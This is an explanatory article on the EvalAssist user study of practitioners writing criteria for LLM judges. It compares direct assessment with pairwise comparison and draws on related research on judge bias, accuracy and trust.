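# Aligning Human and LLM Judgments: the EvalAssist user study by Ashktorab, Geyer and colleagues

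## What did the study set out to learn, and how was it done?

EvalAssist is a web-based tool from IBM Research for writing instructions to an AI judge, a large language model that assesses text, usually another model's output. Using a model this way is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. In 2024, ten IBM researchers asked 15 people who build or evaluate AI systems at work to use the tool on six short tasks. The team recorded what the participants wrote, how they changed it and what they thought of the judge's answers.

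In the EvalAssist user study, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) examined how practitioners write and revise criteria, the descriptions of what an LLM judge should look for. They also asked whether the kind of task and the way of judging affect how often people run the judge, how much they end up agreeing with it and how much they trust it, and which way of judging people prefer.

Zahra Ashktorab, the first author, works at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Werner Geyer, the last author, works in Cambridge, Massachusetts. IBM Research lists Geyer as Chief Scientist for Human-Centered AI and Principal Research Scientist. Their eight coauthors work in Yorktown Heights, Cambridge, Dublin and Buenos Aires.

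### Why teams use AI judges

A team that builds a product on a language model has to choose among many models, prompts and settings, and somebody should check the text that each combination produces. Public benchmarks help with a shortlist, but they measure little of how well a model suits one company's use. *LLM as a Judge Without the Headaches*, the AI Alliance's announcement of EvalAssist's open-source release, gives the politeness, tone and inclusiveness of a chatbot's replies as examples of what benchmarks often miss. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the overlap between an output and a reference text. They work poorly when many different answers would be good, and they cannot be used without a reference text.

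Researchers still treat human rating as the gold standard for evaluating outputs, but it is slow and expensive, and a team needs new ratings each time it changes its prompt. An AI judge can apply a criterion written in ordinary language to as many outputs as the team can pay for.

The judge may not apply the criterion well. *EvalAssist*, a short paper on the tool's workings by Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), cites research from 2023 that found more than 80% agreement between AI judges and human raters. It also cites a 2024 study in which judges missed deliberately introduced drops in quality about half the time. The IBM team therefore designed the tool for a person who tests the judge on a few examples, corrects the criterion and only then runs the judge on a large dataset.

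EvalAssist offers two judgment strategies. In direct assessment, the judge rates each output separately, using answer options that the user wrote, such as "Yes" and "No", or a scale from "Excellent" to "Poor". In pairwise comparison, the judge picks which of two outputs better fits the criterion, and the tool turns these choices into a ranking.

Earlier research suggests that people and language models both find pairwise comparison, or choosing between two texts, easier than grading one, and that small differences show up better side by side. But comparing every pair of *N* outputs takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 judgments, so 10 outputs take 45 comparisons and 100 take 4,950. Direct assessment needs only one judgment per output, but it can miss fine distinctions, and its ratings may shift when the user switches judge models. These arguments concern the judge's accuracy and cost, whereas Ashktorab's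 team studied whether the choice of method changes how users write criteria and react to the results.

### The earlier tool, EvaluLLM

EvalAssist grew out of EvaluLLM, a prototype from the same group that offered only pairwise comparison. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) tested EvaluLLM with eight practitioners who had evaluated language models in their own projects during the previous year. Each participant used an AI judge to find out which model wrote the best headlines for a set of news articles, while sharing their screen over video and thinking aloud.

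A user of EvaluLLM typed a prompt, picked several models to answer it and described a good answer in an empty text box. The tool generated the outputs, had the judge compare them in pairs and ranked the models by the share of comparisons each won. Users could then choose their own favourite outputs without seeing the models' names, and the tool calculated how often the judge agreed with them.

The empty box gave participants too little help. They asked for structured templates they could adapt, and they wanted to revise a criterion over several rounds, since few of them could state in advance what makes a headline good. One participant struggled because the tool required a criterion before it showed any output. Participants also wanted to see, while still rating, whether the judge agreed with them; one said, "Tell me when to quit."

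Participants also wanted to try a criterion on a small sample before doing a full run, because even ten test articles took a while to process. One had noticed that outputs from IBM's Granite model always appeared first and asked whether the system ever switched the positions.

The team built much of this into EvalAssist. The new tool has a structured form for direct assessment, shows the user's answer next to the judge's, and checks whether order affects the result. It also leaves generating outputs to other software. EvaluLLM had sent the same prompt to every model, which didn't suit experienced developers, who tailor prompts to each model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that eight people with one headline task are weak evidence about practitioners in general, but those people's complaints explain most of EvalAssist's design.

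### How EvalAssist works

The user first picks a strategy and then enters the context, which is the information the judge needs to assess the output. For a summary, this would be the original article and perhaps the instruction that produced the summary. Each piece of context gets a name, such as "article", which the user can mention in the criterion.

For direct assessment, the user next defines the criterion by entering a title, a description (often a question, such as whether the summary contains the article's main topic) and any number of answer options, each with an explanation. Pairwise comparison needs only the title and description. The user then pastes in the outputs, selects a judge model and can enter an expected result for each output (an answer option in direct assessment, or a rank in pairwise comparison). The tool later reports whether the judge's result matches the expected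 one.

When the user clicks "Evaluate", the tool sends the judge a chain of prompts.

1. **Assessment.** The judge receives the context, the output and the criterion, and writes a brief assessment. The prompt tells it to stick to the criterion and avoid general remarks. This step borrows from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. **Explanation.** The judge summarises its own assessment. The user sees this summary beside the result as the explanation.
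3. **Selection.** With the assessment still in the dialogue, the tool finds out which of the permitted options the judge considers most likely to be the answer.

The selection step relies on how language models produce text. A model works in small units called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. EvalAssist does not let the judge write its final answer freely. It takes each option in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the dialogue. For an option made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, that probability is

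P(option) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁),

where every factor also depends on the dialogue so far. Software usually adds up the logarithms of these factors, which gives the same order and is easier to compute. Suppose the judge gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over words that are not on the list. The tool records "No" and ignores the rest.

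Ashktorab and colleagues describe comparing the options' first tokens, then their second tokens, and so on, while Desmond and colleagues mention only the first tokens. Either way, the method takes more computing than asking for an answer, but it prevents the judge from inventing an option or replying in a format the software can't read. Pairwise comparison uses the same procedure, with "Response 1" and "Response 2" as the options.

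The explanation comes from what the judge wrote before making its selection, so it is relevant to the result. But it doesn't prove that the judge chose for those reasons, because a model can write a sensible paragraph and then choose on other grounds.

One such ground is the order of the options. A judge's tendency to change its answer when that order changes is called positional bias, and EvalAssist tests for it by running each judgment twice. In direct assessment, the tool shuffles the answer options, so that "Yes, No" might become "No, Yes". In pairwise comparison, it swaps the two outputs. If the answers differ, the tool shows a red warning next to the result, which happened in about a third of the study's evaluations. *EvalAssist*, a workshop paper on the tool by Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025), treats the warning as a sign that the judge is uncertain. A judge may also favour long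 answers or answers it wrote itself, but the tool had no indicator for either.

The paper's appendix gives the prompts for four judges: Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 in its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes, and Prometheus 8x7B v2, a model trained specially for evaluation. Prometheus receives a single prompt that asks for written feedback followed by a result, while the others use the separate prompts described above. Mixtral dates from December 2023 and the other three from 2024, and much more capable models now exist. The findings about how people write criteria may well still hold for newer models, but those about how often people agreed with the judge are more closely tied to the models tested.

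### Four summaries of one article

Ashktorab's team illustrates both strategies with a user who wants to evaluate four summaries of an article. The article describes an auction where a dress that Vivien Leigh wore as Scarlett O'Hara in *Gone with the Wind* sold for $137,000.

Pairwise comparison of four summaries takes 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons. Each summary is compared once with each of the other three, and its win rate is the share of those comparisons it wins. The longest summary won all three of its comparisons, and the other three summaries won two, one and none. The same four summaries had rather different results in direct assessment, where the options were "Yes" and "No".

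| Summary | Pairwise win rate | User's expected result | Judge's result in direct assessment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long; gives the dress, film, price and auction | 100% | Yes | No | No |
| Shorter; gives the dress, film, price and key scenes | 67% | No | No | Yes |
| Opens with the auction house and omits the price | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| Garbled; has "the wind" fetching $137,000 | 0% | No | No | Yes |

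The judge rejected all four summaries, including the pairwise winner. Its explanation for rejecting the winner was that the summary copied the article's first two paragraphs and gave no concise overview. The user had found that summary acceptable, so the judge and the user agreed on three of the four.

The two sets of results are compatible. A ranking identifies the best of the available summaries, even when none is good. Direct assessment shows whether each summary meets a standard. Someone choosing between models might need only the ranking, but someone deciding whether to release a summariser to customers would want to know that the judge had rejected everything it wrote.

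Agreement on three out of four summaries is also less impressive than it sounds. The user rejected three of them, so a judge that answered "No" every time without reading would have agreed just as often. The one disagreement is the informative case. The user can respond to it by rewriting the criterion, trying a different judge model or deciding that the judge has a point.

### The experiment

All 15 participants were IBM employees with experience of evaluating models, in jobs ranging from research intern to Distinguished Engineer. The team recruited them from existing EvalAssist users and through announcements on the company's Slack channels. Their behaviour is informative because the tool is meant for people like them, though they may view their own company's software more favourably than most users would.

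Each participant worked on three tasks.

- **Article summarisation.** Participants judged summaries from an existing research collection. The team asked for a criterion based on "preference" and left it to participants to decide what makes one summary preferable to another.
- **Email inclusivity.** The outputs were invitations to an office Christmas party. The team had generated them with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B, and they varied in how inclusive they were.
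- **Faithfulness of HR answers.** A chatbot answered employees' questions with the help of company documents. In one case a traveller wanted to upgrade to business class with a corporate credit card. An answer counted as faithful if it reflected only information in the document.

The tasks differ in how much they depend on opinion. A reader can check an HR answer against its source, but has no such source for judging whether an invitation is inclusive. Participants wrote very different criteria for the same task.

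Each participant did all three tasks twice, once with direct assessment and once with pairwise comparison, making six task runs per person and 90 in all. This is a within-subjects design, meaning that the same people supply the data for every condition. It suits a small sample because a participant who is unusually trusting or thorough affects both strategies alike.

The weakness of this design is that people learn as they go. Someone who has worked out what an inclusive email looks like can use that idea when they repeat the task with the other strategy. To keep this from favouring one condition, the team randomly assigned participants to different task orders. They could only partly counterbalance the orders, because six tasks have 720 possible orders.

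After a practice task, participants wrote a criterion, ran the judge and looked at the results. They could then edit the criterion, switch to another judge model or revise their own expected results before running the judge again. There was no set number of rounds. According to the slides for the *EvalAssist* conference talk by Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, participants continued until they felt satisfied. Some may therefore have stopped when the judge fully agreed with them, and others when the results looked good enough.

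The tool logged every evaluation, including the criterion, the judge model, the time taken and the final agreement between participant and judge. After each task run, participants filled in a short survey about whether they trusted the judge, had confidence in its judgments, and found the explanations and the positional bias indicator helpful. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Three items on mental effort came from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. At the end of the study, participants said which strategy they preferred and why.

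Two authors read the logged criteria and sorted the edits into types. For the numerical results, the team mostly used repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between conditions by more than chance would explain when the same people take part in every condition. With 15 people, this test can detect large, consistent differences but can easily miss modest ones, so a result of "no significant difference" in this study is weak evidence that two conditions are the same.

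### The two versions of the paper

The team first posted the study in October 2024 as *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*. A revised version, *EvalAssist: Insights on Task-Specific Evaluations and AI-Assisted Judgment Strategy Preferences*, appeared in autumn 2025 at UIST, a user interface research conference, in Busan. The only change to the list of coauthors was that Hyo Jin Do, who presented the work at the conference, replaced Swapnaja Achintalwar.

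The revision rearranges five research questions into four. It adds counts of how often participants made each type of change to their criteria, and a section on limitations. The 15 participants and the main statistics are the same in both versions, so the 2025 paper is a fuller report of the same experiment and should not count as separate confirmation of the results.

EvalAssist has changed since the study was run in 2024. By early 2025 more than 700 people inside IBM had used it, and IBM has since released it as open source. According to its project page, the current version includes newer judges and can generate artificial edge cases for testing a criterion. The study's participants had neither, and tested their criteria on the handful of outputs the researchers gave them.

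## How did practitioners define and revise their criteria?

When participants revised a criterion, they most often added detail. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) sorted the logged final criteria by how specific they were and whether they contained if-then rules, examples, exclusions or extra instructions to the judge. They also labelled what changed in each revision, such as the definition, the answer options or the judge model.

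In direct assessment, the main revisions were making the definition more specific (37%) and changing the judge model (18%). Ashktorab and colleagues don't state what total these percentages come from, and it may be small. By their main count, participants ran 131 evaluations in the 90 task runs. If every task run had at least one, participants went back for another only 41 times. (A later passage in the paper gives 196 evaluations, which would mean 106 times.)

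| Type of revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition | An inclusive email mentions different cultures and holidays and is not exclusive to one culture | The same, but the email should also use terms such as "holiday" and "festive" |
| Broader definition | An inclusive email includes people of every culture, background, gender and so on | The same, but with only culture and background listed |
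| Simpler answer scale | Does the summary contain the article's main topic? Absolutely / Somewhat / No | The same question, with Yes / No |

The labels involve some judgement. The criterion labelled "broader" lost the words "genders, etc.", so it is shorter but arguably covers less. Participants both added and removed options on their scales, and one replaced "Yes" and "No" with four grades from "Excellent" to "Poor".

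In the HR task, one AI engineer changed the judge model and the answer options but never the definition, which combined factual correctness, directly related information, clarity and concision in one criterion. Switching models can improve agreement without making the criterion any clearer, because the new judge may happen to apply it as the user intended.

### Four meanings of "inclusive"

Each participant in the email task had to decide what "inclusive" meant. In their conference slides, Ashktorab and colleagues group the answers under diversity, neutrality, fairness and financial inclusivity.

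The paper reproduces one of the invitations, to a "Multicultural Holiday Celebration". It suggests decorating the office with Christmas trees, Hanukkah menorahs, Kwanzaa kinaras and Diwali lamps, and limits wrapped gifts to $20. The verdicts below come from applying one participant's criterion of each kind to this invitation by hand. They are illustrations, not results from the study.

| Meaning | What the participant's criterion required | Verdict on the invitation |
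|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Mentions different cultures and holidays, including Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali | Pass: it names all four |
| Neutrality | Is very formal and mentions no specific gender, race, ethnicity or culture | Fail: it names several cultures' holidays |
| Fairness | Favours no religion, doesn't assume that everyone celebrates a particular holiday, and avoids denominational words | Unclear: it treats the holidays alike, but it names them |
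| Financial inclusivity | Keeps any price within a $40 limit | Pass: gifts cost less than $20 |

No email can satisfy both the diversity criterion and the neutrality criterion. Two colleagues could each write one of these criteria, agree fully with their own judge, and then choose opposite invitations. That agreement would show that each judge's assessments matched its user's, but the company would still not know which invitation to send. An invitation that mentioned only Christmas would meet the financial criterion as long as the gifts were cheap.

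Participants also used different criteria for summaries. Some wanted factual accuracy or coverage of the main points, and others wanted correct grammar or a length of about 20% of the original article. One required the summary to include the price and date of the Vivien Leigh dress sale. Some asked only for the "best" summary.

Even in the HR task, where participants could compare each answer with a document, some checked for invented facts while others checked whether the answer was correct or followed company policy. These standards differ because an answer can faithfully repeat an outdated document and still be wrong. One criterion was whether the employee had claimed only the permitted fare, which is more about the employee's expenses than the chatbot's answer.

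Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues found a similar split in *MetricMate* (2025), a project that also involved Ashktorab and Geyer. They asked six people to use the same 50 exchanges to write criteria for a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. One participant wanted the bot to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well", but two others welcomed such small talk as a sign of empathy.

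### Instructions that did not fit the tool

Some participants gave the judge instructions it couldn't sensibly follow. One told a pairwise judge to review each summary independently of the others, even though a pairwise judge has to consider two outputs together.

Other participants wrote if-then rules. One criterion for the HR task listed features that made an answer "good", such as a reference to the travel policy, and features that made it "bad". Such rules can work in direct assessment if they match the answer options, but in pairwise comparison they don't help the judge choose between two good answers.

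Participants also entered sample outputs in the fields meant for explaining each answer option. For "Yes", one person wrote "Happy Holidays! let's bring some gifts for all", and for "No", a line about Merry Christmas and Christmas trees. Neither entry specified whether the greeting, the trees or the gifts should determine the judge's answer.

Ashktorab and colleagues think users needed to see the judge's prompts to understand how the tool would process their text. Users had more trouble understanding this in pairwise comparison, where the form gave them little structure. The team writes that these inputs led to "suboptimal results", but leaves to future work how different kinds of revision affect agreement.

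Giving a judge examples can be a good idea if the tool has a place for them, as MetricMate does. It adds examples to the judge's prompt and labels each one as a pass or a failure. The participants who pasted examples into EvalAssist may have been right to include them but used the wrong format.

### Criteria drift

People also revise a criterion because they change their minds about what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change those criteria.

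Nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a model that extracted well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria and turns each one into several possible automatic checks, written either as code or as a prompt for an AI judge. While it prepares the checks, the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those marks.

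Five participants added new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also regretted choosing criteria before looking at outputs and suggested making everyone read at least 20 first.

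Shankar and colleagues also found that people used the same words for different standards. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One took it to mean that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike", while another wanted the model to extract the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

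Shankar's participants changed their criteria as they graded more outputs. In the EvalAssist study, participants had a small, fixed set of outputs and could revise their criteria after seeing the judge's results. They may have edited a criterion because they now wanted something different, or because they wanted the same thing and were looking for wording the judge would follow. The categories of edits don't distinguish between these motives.

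### Criteria that are too narrow or too vague

People's criteria may depend on the outputs they happen to see. Ashktorab and colleagues argue that because participants in their study saw summaries of only one article, their criteria became overly narrow and "failed to generalize" to summaries of other articles.

Ashktorab, Geyer and colleagues do not report testing the criteria on other articles, and they leave generalisation to future work. A criterion that requires the price and date of the Vivien Leigh sale is plainly useless for any other story. The conference slides connect the 37% figure to this problem, but the figure doesn't measure how common the problem was, because a detailed criterion may still apply widely. For example, another company could use the preference for "holiday" and "festive" in its own invitations, and a summary of any article can be about 20% of the original length.

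In a direct test, users would refine a criterion on one set of outputs and then apply the final version to new ones, where the researchers could compare the judge's results with the users' ratings. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) separate their data this way in *PReMISE*, but a model writes the criteria instead of a user.

Their system starts with 1,000 pairs of answers from each of four datasets that record which answer people preferred. A model lists the differences within each pair, and the system merges these into reusable criteria. It then drops the criteria that don't reliably favour the preferred answers. For example, the answers in many pairs may differ in length even though people prefer the longer one only about half the time.

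On 3,000 new pairs from each dataset, this selection raised the judge's average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Revised criteria can therefore improve accuracy on new examples of the same kind, though the gain was modest and the system had far more examples to learn from than an EvalAssist participant did.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) offers weaker evidence because it compares criteria with a reference list. Its model learned criteria from experts' comments and then refined them. Refinement improved coverage of the reference list in five of six fields but slightly increased the share of excessive or inappropriate criteria.

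A criterion can also be so vague that its meaning depends on the LLM judge. Some participants in the EvalAssist study wrote only "The email is inclusive" or "Which is the best summary?" The judge still returns an answer and a plausible explanation, so the user may not notice that the model supplied the standard.

In an example from Roy and colleagues, a company accepts returned electronics within 30 days, but a judge using the criteria "helpful, factual, and clear" might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days. Roy's team had a model rewrite criteria after studying cases where the judge went wrong, for instance by adding what the judge should not reward. Answers written to exploit the criteria then received high scores 36.0% of the time, down from 46.4%. The rewriting rules excluded details that applied to only one prompt, so the new criteria could be more precise and still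 reusable.

An LLM judge may not follow even a precise criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which models often relied on their own interpretations of common quality criteria instead of their instructions.

### Remedies and later tools

Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users more varied examples to prevent narrow criteria. For instance, a user could upload a large dataset and let the tool pick a diverse sample. For inputs that don't fit the tool, the team suggests making the judge's prompts visible, offering examples that users can adapt and correcting criteria automatically. The team also wants everyone with a stake in the result, including end users, to agree on what "inclusive" means before relying on a judge, since the other changes would not settle the definition.

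*LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use AI judges, covers many of the same problems. Its questions include how the user validated the criteria, whose values those criteria reflect, whether the test data contained hard cases, and whether the criteria changed after the user tuned the judge.

IBM researchers added a generator of artificial test data to EvalAssist in 2025. Before building it, they interviewed five practitioners at the company (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, 2025). Several distrusted artificial data for evaluation, and one called it a "copy of a copy". Many doubted that a model could write the ambiguous cases they needed.

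The generator lets a user choose a subject area, the writer's persona, the length and the number of examples for each answer option. The user can also request borderline cases. For these, a model first writes a hidden definition of an answer that falls between the user's options, then an output to match. For a toxicity criterion with the options "Yes" and "No", the hidden definition included sarcasm and indirect language that readers might find offensive.

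Users still have to check the generator's output. In one example from the paper's appendix, a prompt for a toxic reply to a billing question produces a polite one that merely calls the system "a little finicky". Each batch also has only one context, so all the summaries in a batch would concern the same article. To test whether a criterion suits other articles, the user would have to generate several batches.

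The team tried the generator in a pilot with five people. Only two of them used EvalAssist both with and without it. People without the generator struggled to invent test cases, and one person who had it found the work faster and less demanding. Santillán Cooper and colleagues don't report whether using the generator led to criteria that worked better on new data. The generator also did not yet support pairwise comparison.

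MetricMate is meant for people who recognise a bad output but can't explain what is wrong with it, a problem participants had in the hospital chatbot exercise. Users sort outputs into groups, and a model suggests what distinguishes the groups. The tool can also divide a broad criterion into smaller checks, so "friendliness" might become checks for greetings and a friendly tone.

For each check, the user sees outputs that pass and outputs that fail. If the user disagrees with the judge about an output, the tool adds the corrected example to the judge's prompt before the judge evaluates the full dataset. Gebreegziabher and colleagues based the design on their work with the six participants and were still planning a formal user study to find out how well it works.

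## Which way of judging did they prefer, and why?

At the end of the study, seven of the 15 participants said they preferred direct assessment and four preferred pairwise comparison. The other four said their preference depended on the task or that they would like to combine the two.

This lead for direct assessment is too small to show what practitioners in general prefer. If the 11 people who picked one strategy had each chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 would happen about 55% of the time (two-sided binomial test). Only a split of 10 to 1 or 11 to 0 would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some participants had also used EvalAssist before, so habit may have influenced their choice.

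### Reasons for each choice

People who preferred direct assessment found it clearer and felt they had more control. Participant 14, a research intern, said, "I can control more the outcomes of the model." Direct assessment does give users more to control, because they write the answer options and explain each one.

Participant 3, a software developer, objected that rankings are only relative: "if we have all bad outputs, we would still have some ordering". This happened with the four summaries of the Vivien Leigh article. One won every comparison, even though the judge rejected all four in direct assessment.

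Participant 1, an AI engineer, found rankings harder to interpret because more than one order can be correct. For example, if two summaries are about equally good, the user and the judge may each put a different one first, and the tool then reports a disagreement even though neither is wrong.

Those who preferred pairwise comparison mostly found its criteria easier to write. Participant 5, a software engineer, liked writing the whole criterion in one sentence without thinking about a rubric. Participant 7, an AI engineer, gave summaries as the main example, because "the 'goodness' of a summary is very abstract and can be broad". A reader with two summaries side by side can often tell which is better, even though it is hard to define in advance what separates an excellent summary from a good one.

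The risk is that such a short criterion leaves the judge to set the standard, as "Which is the best summary?" did.

Among the undecided, Participant 8, a senior technical architect, would use direct assessment for classification or compliance, and pairwise comparison when only the best result matters. Participant 4, a data scientist, wanted both kinds of result because direct assessment rates each output independently and pairwise comparison shows how the outputs compare.

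In their workshop paper on the tool, Ashktorab and colleagues summarise these answers as a preference for direct assessment in structured tasks and pairwise comparison in subjective ones. That is a fair reading of the comments, but the 7–4–4 count of overall preferences doesn't show how they varied by task.

### Differences in behaviour and ratings

With direct assessment, participants ran the judge more often and found its explanations more helpful. In the table, *F* compares the differences between conditions with the remaining variation within them, and *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if the conditions did not really differ.

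| Measure | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per task run | 0.72 more with direct assessment | F(1, 14) = 12.64, p = 0.003 |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1 to 5) | 0.73 higher with direct assessment | F(1, 14) = 7.79, p = 0.014 |
| Mental load, by strategy | No significant difference | F(1, 14) = 3.02, p = 0.10 |
| Mental load, by task | 0.78 higher for summaries than for HR answers | F(2, 28) = 9.41, p = 0.0008 |

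Participants ran an average of about 1.8 evaluations per task run with direct assessment and 1.1 with pairwise comparison, or roughly 82 evaluations against 49 in total. These figures are calculated from the 0.72 difference between the two averages, the 131 evaluations overall, and the 45 task runs for each strategy. If every task run had at least one evaluation, participants repeated a pairwise evaluation only about four times, and at least 41 of the 45 pairwise runs ended after a single try.

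With the other total of 196, which appears only in the 2024 version of the paper, the averages would be about 2.5 for direct assessment and 1.8 for pairwise, so repeating a pairwise evaluation would have been fairly common. Direct assessment is ahead under either total, as it is in the paper's chart of evaluation counts.

Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people ran more evaluations with direct assessment because it gave them a greater sense of control, which made them more engaged. Participant 14's comment about control fits this, but a simpler explanation is that a rubric has more parts to edit, so a user who is unhappy with a result has more things to try. For example, they can reword or remove an answer option, while a pairwise criterion has no options to change.

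Participants carried on until they were satisfied, so they may also have run more evaluations because the first one disappointed them. Counting evaluations would then make someone who got an acceptable ranking on the first attempt look less engaged than someone who struggled with a rubric.

The tool's layout may have mattered too. In direct assessment, the explanation appeared beside each result. In pairwise comparison, users had to click on a result to open a pop-up, which held a separate explanation for every comparison. Participants said they often didn't notice these explanations. One who did read them, during the email task, realised that the criterion could be more specific. Hiding the explanations may therefore have removed a reason to revise the criterion and run the judge again.

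The layout also makes the helpfulness ratings hard to interpret. The advantage for direct assessment did not vary significantly between tasks, but its explanations were visible while the pairwise ones were hidden. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend making pairwise explanations shorter and easier to find. A test with equally visible explanations would show whether people find one kind more helpful.

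Mental load depended more clearly on the task than on the way of judging. Summaries may have been harder because participants had to decide the standard themselves. Some participants found pairwise criteria easier to write, but the ratings show no clear reduction in effort. One of the three survey items was about whether participants felt successful, which is not quite the same as how hard they worked.

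### Which strategy makes the judge more accurate?

People may prefer a strategy that makes the judge less accurate. The EvalAssist study did not test accuracy, since its only correct answers were the results participants expected.

Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges were often more accurate on benchmarks when they used pairwise comparison. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had already argued in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one.

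Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested this idea with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) in areas such as precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared all three pairs. They then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

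The lawyers favoured the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of pairwise judgments. Their rubric scores ranked the two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairwise judgments were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, while a rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

The gap was much wider when Yang's team pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and ranked the three quality levels. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the intended order and 0 means no relationship, pairwise comparison scored 0.908 and the rubrics scored 0.150. Pooling helps because individual mistakes tend to cancel out when most people favor the right answer. A practitioner who runs one judge once would probably see a gap closer to the modest one in individual judgments.

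All eight AI judges that the team tested also did better with pairwise comparison. But some of the difference may come from the design of these rubrics, which awarded points for many separate features and subtracted points for mistakes, while EvalAssist uses a single criterion with a few answer options. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the deductions offset the extra points that better answers earned, and removing the deductions substantially improved the rubric results.

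Answer length also complicates the comparison. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' pairwise judgments. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their original pairs after the team had replaced each weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one. The share of judgments favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. Let *L* be the advantage, in percentage points, that goes with being longer, and *Q* the advantage that comes from everything else:

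before = 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after = 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *L* = 13.3, which leaves *Q* = 7.0. By this estimate, about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The lawyers were not necessarily biased, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answer may have changed more than its length.

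When two responses differ in style, direct assessment can be more reliable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges from the Llama and Qwen model families. They first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. In pairwise comparison, the judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time. When they scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 7, the preferred response changed about 9% of the time.

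In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt, so neither was better. The pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time, while judges that scored each response separately gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When one response broke some instructions, both methods generally identified the better response. But when the worse response also sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply while separate scoring remained stable. The drop was especially sharp when that response had broken only one or two of the three instructions.

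Pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent. Tripathi and colleagues tested Llama 3 in the two sizes that EvalAssist offered, and looked for cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but did not prefer A to C. They found this in 10.8% of samples with the smaller model and 7.6% with the larger one. If the judge prefers C to A in such a case, each output wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have the same win rate in EvalAssist.

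The results of the two experiments are compatible if comparing texts side by side makes a judge more sensitive to any difference between them, whether or not it is relevant to quality. In Yang's experiment, the most obvious difference was length, and the longer answer was nearly always meant to be better. Tripathi's team added differences that had nothing to do with quality.

For the HR task, direct assessment seems the safer choice, since checking an answer against a document is similar to checking whether a response followed instructions. Pairwise comparison makes more sense for choosing among acceptable summaries, preferably of similar length. In the Vivien Leigh example, the longest summary won all its comparisons, and the result alone doesn't show whether it won because of its content or its length.

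### Combining the two

Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that tools offer both strategies, so that people can use direct assessment for objective tasks and pairwise comparison for subjective ones. Yang and colleagues suggest another combination, in which evaluators use a rubric to guide their comparisons instead of adding up points.

The EvalAssist team also proposes using direct assessment to filter the outputs, then pairwise comparison to rank the best of them. This would meet Participant 3's objection, because there would be no winner if every output failed the first stage. It would also save a lot of computing. If direct assessment reduced 100 outputs to 10, the process would take 100 ratings and 45 comparisons, or 145 judgments, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair of the original 100.

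The team leaves testing this to future research. The main risk is that the filter throws out something good, which the ranking stage cannot recover. It would have removed all four Vivien Leigh summaries, including the one the user considered acceptable.

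## When did they trust the judge, and what happened when it disagreed with them?

Participants' trust in the judge did not differ significantly between the three tasks or between the two judgment strategies. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that users see both strategies as "equally trustworthy". But a study with 15 people can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't establish that users trust them equally.

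Suppose people trusted direct assessment half a point more on average, on the five-point scale, and the gap varied between people with a standard deviation of one point. A paired test with 15 participants would detect that difference less than half the time. The average gap would have to be about 0.8 points for an 80% chance of detection. To show that trust is equal, researchers would need to decide what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

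Participants rated their trust only after they had finished revising, which may also have hidden a difference. A strategy that began badly and took several rounds could end with the same score as one that worked immediately. The median trust score was 4 out of 5, so many participants also had little room to score one strategy higher than the other.

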